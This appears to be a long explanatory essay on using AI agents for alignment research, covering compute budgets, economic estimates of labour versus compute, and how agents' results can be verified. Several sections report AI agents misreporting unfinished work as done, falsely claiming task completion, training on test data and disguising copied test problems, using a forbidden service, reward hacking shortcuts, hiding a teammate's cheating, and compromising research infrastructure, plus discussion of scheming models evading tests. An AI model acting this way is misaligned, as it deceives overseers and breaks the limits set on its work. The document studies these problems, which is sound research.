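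The test has a serious weakness as a measure of taste, because a good researcher might have run different experiments from the ones in the paper. Some of the models' ideas that didn't match the paper's were sensible, such as checking whether an outsider could discover what triggers a model's bad behaviour. A commenter who had built a similar test also criticized the small number of papers and an implausible claim that two of the models had memorized one of the papers. The authors later corrected that claim. But the results suggest that models from different companies can share blind spots, in which case running more of them adds less diversity than it seems to.

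*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested seven models on 36 long AI research and development tasks and concluded that today's agents work more like engineering optimizers than fully autonomous researchers. It also found that the models differed more in reliability than in their best performance. On tasks with a trustworthy score, running a weaker model several times and keeping the best result should therefore make up for much of its disadvantage.

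No one has such a score for the personas question yet. A team could ask sixty agents to each propose a different way to describe a model's character, but ranking the proposals by the personas agent's word lists would favour methods that teach a model to use the listed words. To choose well, the team would first have to decide what a map of personas is for, such as predicting which models will hack rewards, and then build a test of that.

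## Would more computing power have helped?

An agent needs computing power both for its language model and for its experiments, and a project can run short of one while it has plenty of the other. The published figures don't always separate the two, but they show how small most of these projects were:

| Work | Running the language model | Running the experiments | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
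| Labelling and scoring 1.5 million features of GPT-2 | An estimated $1,300 with Llama 3.1, or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No training, since GPT-2 only has to process text | EleutherAI |
| Weak supervision, 800 agent-hours | About $18,000, including the experiments | Under two hours per training run | Wen and colleagues |
| One of the ten known failures | About $4 per agent-hour, so up to $960 for five agents over 48 hours | About 30 minutes of training per method on one H200, a data-centre chip from Nvidia | Chen and colleagues |
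| One open question | $3,000 available, of which the two main runs used roughly $1,000 and $1,200 | Hundreds of GPU-hours (one graphics chip working for an hour), from a separate budget | Kirgis and colleagues |

### Cheap labels, dearer checks

OpenAI listed heavy use of computing power among the limitations of its 2023 method for labelling neurons. A year later, EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million features with earlier methods would cost about $200,000. Its own method was cheaper, and much of the saving came from scoring. A model had to read about 24,000 tokens to score a label on five passages by simulation, but fewer than 800 with the detection test.

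At July 2024 prices, the small model GPT-4o mini could write a million labels for $160. Testing each label on five passages cost another $125 with detection, or $4,700 with simulation. Five passages are too few for a thorough test, and using a hundred would cost 20 times as much, or $2,500 with detection. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) used a hundred passages for each of two tests. It cost about $5 to label 540 features and $45 to score them.

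More computing power would therefore have helped the early labellers, mainly by letting them run more checks, but choosing the right check matters more. The neuron labelled "the years 2000 and 2001" was active only on "2000", so testing it on a text containing "2001" would have exposed the error. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", as assumed earlier, a hundred random passages would include such a text about 10% of the time, and a thousand would include one about 63% of the time. Someone who thought of trying "2001" could do the same test with a single sentence.

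### Money left over

More computing power would hardly have helped the agents that worked on open questions, because they left most of their budgets unspent. Over six days, the personas agent spent just over a third of its $3,000 for language-model calls, and the TabPFN agent spent about 40%. That is only $7 or $8 an hour.

Kirgis and colleagues set the budgets using the original authors' estimates of what one question from each paper would need. The reviewers objected mainly to the choice of data and experiments and to the reasoning, not to the number of experiments. The team expects more time would have produced longer papers with the same faults, and doubts that even several extra weeks would have led the agents to a positive result.

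The personas agent was also willing to use chip time. It repeated its negative finding on models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using about seven GPU-hours per repetition. On the last day, it ran three chips for nine hours on a new method, which failed. But the training texts that its reviewer objected to remained few and poorly justified. With more chips, the agent would probably have just repeated the same weak experiment more times.

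The unspent budget shows only that these agents, given their judgment, had no use for more compute. A better researcher might have used up the same budget. The original authors' training runs used far more GPU-hours than the agents' did, and the authors also spent much longer on their papers.

GPT-5.6 Sol did use up its $3,000 budget when it repeated the TabPFN project. It spent about $60 an hour and ran out in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It had spent most of the money trying out hypotheses before it began testing a candidate at larger scale. Kirgis and colleagues say this partly explains why its experiments were too small to support its conclusions.

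A larger budget might have improved that run, but reserving half the original budget for testing the best candidate might have helped as much. Researchers could tell which mattered by giving the agent another $3,000 when the first $3,000 ran out and seeing whether it ran a proper test or just tried more hypotheses.

Kirgis and colleagues tentatively think that letting the model reason for longer within each call might help, since their trial runs without extended reasoning were worse. They couldn't test this fully because agents on the highest reasoning setting often timed out. Extra computing power may therefore help more if agents use it to reason longer at each step than if they use it to work for more days.

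### What more agents or faster chips would buy

Computing power led to results more directly when the agents had a score to improve. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour, while an agent cost $4 an hour. Overtaking the best human idea took an average of 32 hours of agent work, which cost about $130 in language-model calls, less than a researcher earned in an hour. The $130 excludes the cost of the chips.

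The agents were cheap enough to run by the thousand, which Wen and colleagues suggest could in principle compress months of human research into hours. But their own agents needed time to learn from earlier results. If 800 agents had worked for one hour each, the total would have been the same 800 agent-hours, but an agent whose training run took nearly two hours would not have finished it, and no agent could have built on the result. Extra agents also tend to repeat each other's work, as the team without assigned directions did.

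Faster chips would have made a modest difference to the search for repairs. Trying about 150 methods per failure, with half an hour of training for each, takes 75 GPU-hours, or 15 hours on each of five chips. If the search lasts the full 48 hours, the other 33 are spent on reading, writing, coding, review and evaluation. Even if training took no time, the agents could try only about one and a half times as many methods.

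### When one test takes three days

Training took so little of the time because the researchers had picked problems whose experiments needed little computing power. Wen and colleagues chose small models partly to keep each run under two hours. Chen and colleagues chose capability tests that take only minutes on one chip. In the Opus 4.8 trial, the researchers limited the agent to creating training data so that each attempt would be fast and need little computing power. These projects can't show how much computing power matters when experiments need a lot of it.

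Some alignment failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days. Suppose that testing one repair for such a failure takes three days on one chip. The original 75 GPU-hours would then be enough for only one test. Testing 150 methods would take 10,800 GPU-hours, 144 times as many, or 90 days on five chips.

More chips allow more tests per round, but each round still takes three days. A company that bought 150 chips could test every method in one round, but then no method could benefit from the results of another. With 30 chips, the agents would get five rounds in 15 days and could revise their methods between rounds. Their advantage over the human proposals seems to have come largely from being able to test and revise.

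The failure might also be rare. If an unrepaired model misbehaves in one long run out of 50, a single clean run after the repair is almost no evidence that the repair worked. Researchers would need about 150 clean runs in a row to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen at all. At three days each, those runs would take 450 days of chip time for one method, while the whole search for a sycophancy repair took about three days.

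Because of delays like these, Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on such failures. They worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

### From small models to large ones

Running experiments with little compute also means using small models, which can favour the wrong method. Suppose method A improves a score by five points on a model with two billion parameters but does nothing on one with 72 billion, while method B improves it by one point on the small model and six on the large one. A search on the small model would pick A, and more searching there would only make the researchers more confident in the wrong choice.

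Some evidence suggests that the value of an improvement depends on scale. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a language model. The estimate suggests that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale, but 2.5 a year at the scale of the largest models. Over five years, that compounds to about 8-fold and 98-fold. Alignment training may behave differently, but if it follows the same pattern, small experiments would miss much of the value of some ideas.

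Checking this means training large models. The computing power needed to train on a given set of examples grows roughly in proportion to a model's size, so a run that takes half a GPU-hour on a two-billion-parameter model would take about 18 GPU-hours at 72 billion. Repeating the whole search at that size would take 2,700 GPU-hours. Testing only the five methods that did best on the small model would take 90, which is still more than the original search. It would also find the best method for the large model only if that method was among the five.

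The few checks so far have had mixed results. The repairs for known failures carried over to somewhat larger models, but the weak-supervision trial on Claude Sonnet 4 showed no measurable gain. The Opus 4.8 trial showed that a company with enough chips can keep the search fast even on a very large model, but most researchers outside such companies don't have enough chips to do this.

### Can more thinking replace experiments?

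Economists ask a broader version of this question about AI development. If agents make research labour abundant but the chips for experiments remain scarce, will progress continue? Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe research effort with a standard formula. If labour *L* and research compute *C* have equal weight, it is:

effort = (½ *C*^((σ − 1)/σ) + ½ *L*^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

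Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. Suppose *C* stays at 1 while agents raise *L* from 1 to 100. If σ is 2, research effort rises about 30-fold. If σ is 0.5, it almost doubles, and no amount of extra labour would make it more than double.

There are plausible arguments both for and against the view that more thinking can largely substitute for computing power. Thinking can replace some experiments, because researchers can design better ones, discard weak ideas early and learn from small trials. But a good idea eventually needs a full-scale test, and that requires chips regardless of how much thinking went into it.

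Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how four AI companies changed their mix of staff and research compute between 2014 and 2024, as compute became cheaper relative to wages. Their first model gave 2.58, which means that labour can readily replace compute. Their second model was based on how many experiments close to the size of the largest models each company could afford, and it gave −0.10. σ cannot be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

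Both estimates rest on only 27 data points, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over time. The first estimate is also uncertain, because it fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute another way, which moved it just across the line from substitutes to complements.

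Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now call these findings inconclusive. They cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs. That is a ratio of nine to one, whereas the earlier paper assumed one to three. The two figures may be based on different definitions of research compute, but the gap between them shows that outsiders know little about it.

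Much of the disagreement is about whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) says the limited data suggest that if experiments do have to grow, they would hold back a software-driven intelligence explosion, but that it is unclear whether they have to. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves this bottleneck out of its model. In Whitfill and Wu's example, if researchers can extrapolate reliably from experiments a thousandth of the full size, the chips needed for one full-size experiment are enough for a thousand useful ones.

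Alignment research probably contains both kinds of work. If a fix for sycophancy developed on a small model also works on larger ones, cheap agent labour can replace large experiments. It can't do so when a failure appears only in the largest models after days of work. Agents and experiments may also compete for the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference (running models to write code) had grown 100-fold in six months.

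Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies could measure the trade-off between labour and experimental compute by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of each. They acknowledge that this would be expensive, and propose replacing human labour with AI labour to reduce the cost. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

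## Can the agents' results be trusted without redoing the work?

More chips and more agents produce more results, and somebody has to decide which results to believe. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. If its researchers did nothing but check that work, they would have just over two and a half hours for each day of it. Handing work to agents saves time only if checking a result is much quicker than producing it.

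### How often agents need help or misreport

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether coding agents had succeeded at the tasks its researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026. But among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half involved at least one human intervention. That figure counts both rescuing a stuck agent and making a small change of plan. It also excludes tasks with uncertain outcomes, where a human check probably matters most.

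Failures are worse when the agent reports success and nobody checks, because a researcher who has to intervene at least knows that something needs attention. In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt described this problem in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, drawing mostly on his own work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large tasks that were hard to check, the models often skipped the difficult parts and then wrote reports implying they had finished. When he asked whether they had followed all the instructions, they usually admitted they hadn't.

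In one case, an agent built a dataset of questions meant to take several steps to answer, but each question gave away the result of an intermediate step. When asked to show some of the data, the agent produced a neat sample and mentioned no problem. It named the flaw immediately when asked whether there were any issues.

Greenblatt says he uses models on harder and less checkable tasks than most people do, so his experience may not be typical. In the discussion of *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an AI lab employee who sometimes calls current models "pretty aligned" objected to the post's mood but not to any of its particular claims. Bowkis and colleagues cite similar evidence about another company's model. In an OpenAI test, GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible coding task in 29% of samples. But the agents that worked on personas and TabPFN reported their failed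 experiments honestly.

Cheating is easier to count when the rules are explicit. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours on one chip to train a small language model for a particular benchmark. The rules forbade training on the test questions or submitting a different model. In an extended round of testing, an AI judge that read the agents' code and data flagged 23 cases of contamination (test material in the training data) across five agents. Twelve of these came from 84 runs of Claude Opus 4.6.

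Some agents loaded the test set and trained on it directly. Others copied test questions into their scripts as "synthetic" examples, and Opus 4.6 once changed only the function names in the problems it copied. It also used a public dataset containing problems derived from the benchmark, which a careful human might have done by accident. In an earlier run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max acknowledged that it wasn't allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's paid service, then did so about four and a half hours later, when the rule had probably dropped out of its context.

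Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding such routes, because Opus 4.6 had both the highest score and the most flags. But Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score and no flags. The judge may also have missed some cases and wrongly flagged others.

### A score that fails on new data

An agent can also produce a misleading result without touching the test answers. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts in tables of artificial data. In one task, each row belongs to an entity, such as a user, and the agent has to predict a number that depends partly on the other columns and partly on a random amount fixed for each user. The same users appear in the training data and the public test, so a program can look up a user's average and get a very low error. The hidden test contains only new users, for whom the lookup is useless.

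Across three such tasks and seven agents, the AI judges classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. Half the runs included a warning about such shortcuts, which lowered the rate from 60.2% to 54.0%. Asking the agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they logged it made no difference.

"Reward hacking" is a harsh name for some of these runs. Without the warning, the instructions asked for the best score on the public test, and averaging by user is a sensible way to get it if the same users will come back. The judges could also count a run as hacking if ordinary optimization had produced a solution that failed on new data. But in either case the public score would have misled anyone who relied on it, and the agents often knew about the problem. Six of the seven agents showed that they had recognised the shortcut in at least 88% of their runs that both judges flagged.

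### What a rerun or a second agent catches

Rerunning an experiment exposes a lucky result or a number that never came from the experiment. It won't catch test questions in the training data, because the second run uses the same data and gets the same inflated score. New test data can reveal the problem even if nobody has guessed what went wrong, as the hidden test did in BaitBench.

New data are less useful if they share the flaw, as the second test set in the weak-supervision project sometimes did. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend developing methods on several kinds of data and then testing them on entirely new datasets.

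A second agent can compare a report with the code behind it if it can see the code. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined two systems that write research papers, the AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory. They invented a classification task with strings of coloured shapes so that the systems couldn't have seen it during training. Both systems favoured experiments that scored well on the test data, even when the training or validation results were weak, which makes the method look better than it is. The systems also sometimes made up their own data or used only part of the data provided, without disclosing this in the papers.

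Luo and colleagues then had a language model judge whether projects contained flaws like these. The model was right 51% of the time when given only the finished paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code. A reviewer who reads only the paper can't see which results the system threw away.

Greenblatt found that a write-up could mislead reviewers even when they had access to the work. He once had several agents work on a task with a numerical score, then asked another agent to merge their approaches. That agent didn't mention that one approach was cheating, although it said so immediately when he asked. As a result, he wasted time tuning the combined approach. Reviews worked better when he named the kind of cheating to look for, but they sometimes failed even then.

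People can only name a kind of cheating they already know about, and Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of the hacks their agents found. A monitor in the repair project flagged 39 methods, but that count doesn't show how many it missed. In the circuit experiments, Claude already knew the published answer for Mary and John, and neither rerunning the experiments nor reviewing the explanations would have revealed this.

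### When no test would expose the error

Tests can expose each of the errors described so far, but Bowkis and colleagues are more concerned about errors that nobody has a test for. They imagine a company that uses each generation of agents to help align the next. Before deploying a new model, the company combines its evidence into an estimate of the probability that the model is scheming, or pursuing a hidden goal. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if no agent deliberately sabotages the research.

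The argument starts by distinguishing crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to check. Few people could define a bus precisely, for example, but they agree on whether a photograph contains one. The problem is fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically wrong. Many 19th-century physicists, for instance, believed without good evidence that light waves travelled through a medium called the aether.

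Many tasks in alignment research produce results that take judgment to evaluate, because researchers have to measure safety indirectly. Anyone can check a small model's score on an honesty test, but people have to judge how much they can infer from it about a far more capable model. An agent trained on people's judgments will tend to learn their mistakes too.

Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why the agents' mistakes may be harder to spot. The first is that training pushes agents to produce work people approve of. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent's reports contain ten obvious errors and ten subtle ones, and that reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. They find ten errors and miss ten. If training on their approval then removes nine of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones, reviewers will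 find only about two errors but still miss about nine, so the reports will look much more reliable than they are.

Agents may also make mistakes that no human would make, so reviewers don't think to look for them. For instance, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", and the model could tell from the name that it was being tested. This is easy to fix once someone notices it.

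Third, agents built from the same model share its training and blind spots, so their errors are more likely to coincide than those of separate human researchers. Fourth, agents can produce far more research than people can, which pressures reviewers to read quickly and makes it harder to see which results depend on the same assumption. Finally, a solution for a superhuman system might rest on arguments that people cannot follow.

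Some of these reasons have more support than others. Models have already shown shared blind spots. For example, models from several companies missed the same follow-up experiments. The possibility that agents will make arguments humans can't understand is still speculative, and Wen and colleagues say their agents' ideas remain understandable.

### No safe way to learn from a wrong deployment

Later experiments have often corrected scientists' poor judgment, as they eventually did with the aether. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment can't rely on this. A company that wrongly concludes that a very capable model is safe may discover its mistake only after the model has done catastrophic harm. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a researcher at the AI Security Institute, calls such tasks "unsafe to verify". Developers can try a change meant to make a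 model better at programming, see what happens and adjust. If alignment lacks this kind of feedback, agents may speed up capability research more than alignment research.

The argument doesn't apply to every deployment. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company shut down a service used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It had misjudged its safeguards but could still correct them. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch. They worry about a later model that could do irreversible harm the first time it misbehaves, after people had judged its safety with methods tested only on weaker models.

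### Ten tests that share a flaw

Combining evidence can go wrong even if every study is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each find evidence that a new model isn't scheming. If all ten assume the same theory of what drives the model's behaviour, and that theory is wrong, they could all be misleading.

Suppose that each of ten tests has a 30% chance of missing a dangerous flaw in a model. If the tests are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is

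0.3^10 ≈ 0.000006,

or about 6 in a million. Now suppose there is also a 5% chance that the tests share a weakness that makes all of them miss the flaw. The chance that they all miss it becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.000006 ≈ 0.05,

or about 5%, which is more than 8,000 times higher.

The difference matters when the company has to decide whether to deploy the model. If the company initially thought the model had a 20% chance of having the flaw, and a model without the flaw always passes, then treating ten passes as independent would lower that chance to about one in 700,000. With the possible shared weakness, the correct figure is about one in 80.

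Ten more tests of the same kind would hardly change this, because they would share the same weakness. Using different methods helps much more. If five of the original ten tests used one method and five used another, and each method had an independent 5% chance of failing completely, the chance that all ten missed the flaw would fall from 5% to about 0.3%.

In practice, someone has to estimate the chance of a shared weakness, and a figure like 5% is another fuzzy judgment. The connection between two papers that use the same interpretability tool is easy to see, but others are harder to spot. Three groups of studies can be dependent when taken together even if each pair is independent. The connections can also change when a new model learns to do something that many earlier papers assumed models couldn't do.

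A commenter on the paper by Bowkis and colleagues argues that better ways of combining evidence can't correct a mistake in how everyone has framed the question. The commenter's example is aircraft in the 1980s and 1990s that flew into the ground while the autopilot did exactly what its specification required. Engineers had checked whether the automation met its specification, but it took outside human-factors researchers to show that pilots could misunderstand what it was doing.

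### Is evaluation design the bottleneck?

Wen and colleagues are more optimistic. They write that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing evaluations, which means choosing data, models and measures on which agents can improve without merely fitting the test. With a good enough evaluation, people would not have to follow every step an agent took. They also say that checking the agents' ideas was far quicker than inventing them would have been.

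That comparison is the researchers' own impression of one project. It doesn't count the substantial effort they had already put into building datasets that were hard to cheat on, which was much of the work of verifying the results.

Both groups expect agents to do well when they have a reliable score, and expect the agents' ideas to become harder to check. They disagree about how much reliable scores can advance alignment research. The weak-supervision project had an answer key, but none exists for whether a superhuman model is honest. Designing an evaluation for honesty requires deciding whether a proxy measures the right thing. Bowkis and colleagues think human judgment is unreliable on this kind of task. If evaluation design is now the bottleneck, much of the difficulty of verifying results lies in designing the evaluations.

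Carlsmith thinks much empirical alignment research looks like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating, but that some other kinds of alignment research may be much harder to judge. For example, a team can test whether a training method reduces flattery in new conversations without repeating the agents' search. It is much harder to tell whether the result means that a more capable model won't hide its aims, and repeating the search wouldn't answer that. The same project can raise both questions, and a good answer to the first can make people overconfident about the second.

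Wen and colleagues hope that better weak-supervision methods will eventually bridge this gap, but it would be hard to tell whether the methods had succeeded on work that has no score.

### Three proposed remedies

One approach, known as generalisation, is to train agents on tasks that people can check and rely on the skill carrying over to harder ones. For example, a company could train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it would learn enough about honesty to design better ones. If the existing tests measure something else, such as how well a model recognises that it is being tested, the agent will learn about that instead. Bowkis and colleagues point out that researchers can't measure how well the skill carries over unless they can already evaluate the harder task. Otherwise, they would need a theory of generalisation good enough to predict it, and none exists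 yet.

Scalable oversight aims to help people judge work too difficult for them to judge unaided. In one version, called debate, two agents argue over a claim until they have narrowed their disagreement to a single point, which a person then decides. This should help when the point is a matter of fact, such as whether a script used test data. But the point may be a difficult judgment, such as how relevant an experiment on a small model is to a large one. Breaking up the problem is still useful if each piece is easier to judge than the whole.

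Putting the pieces back together is a more serious difficulty. Debate works best for arguments in which the conclusion follows if every step is correct. In the ten-test example, a person could correctly confirm that the model passed each test and still be far too confident that it was safe. Bowkis and colleagues say that existing methods don't handle this satisfactorily. They suggest borrowing from safety-critical engineering, where one proposal is to map the connections between pieces of evidence in a network of probabilities.

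They also propose having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people could read properly. The agent's score would depend on how well another agent could use those studies to predict the original conclusions. This would reduce the reading, but if the original conclusions were all wrong in the same way, the agent would still score well by producing studies that led to the same wrong conclusions.

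The third remedy is to make the agents' work easier to read. Wen and colleagues suggest training agents to produce work that people can understand, since agents rewarded only for results may eventually find methods that nobody can follow. They also note that agents can record every failed attempt, while human researchers rarely publish theirs. Luo and colleagues want journals and conferences to require logs and code with any AI-produced paper. Their 74% figure is the best evidence here that such records help.

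But their auditor was still wrong about a quarter of the time, and full records take people a long time to read, as the study of the personas and TabPFN agents showed. Short, clear summaries are quicker to read, but summaries are also what misled Greenblatt's reviewers. Training agents to write clearer summaries could make them more misleading if the reward depended on whether readers found them convincing.

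Bowkis and colleagues suggest an experiment with a more useful measure of success. One team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team would try to find them with the help of other agents. Researchers could then compare different kinds of reports, reviewers and debates by how many hidden errors each helped people find. Like the auditing games, this would test only for errors that somebody thought to plant.
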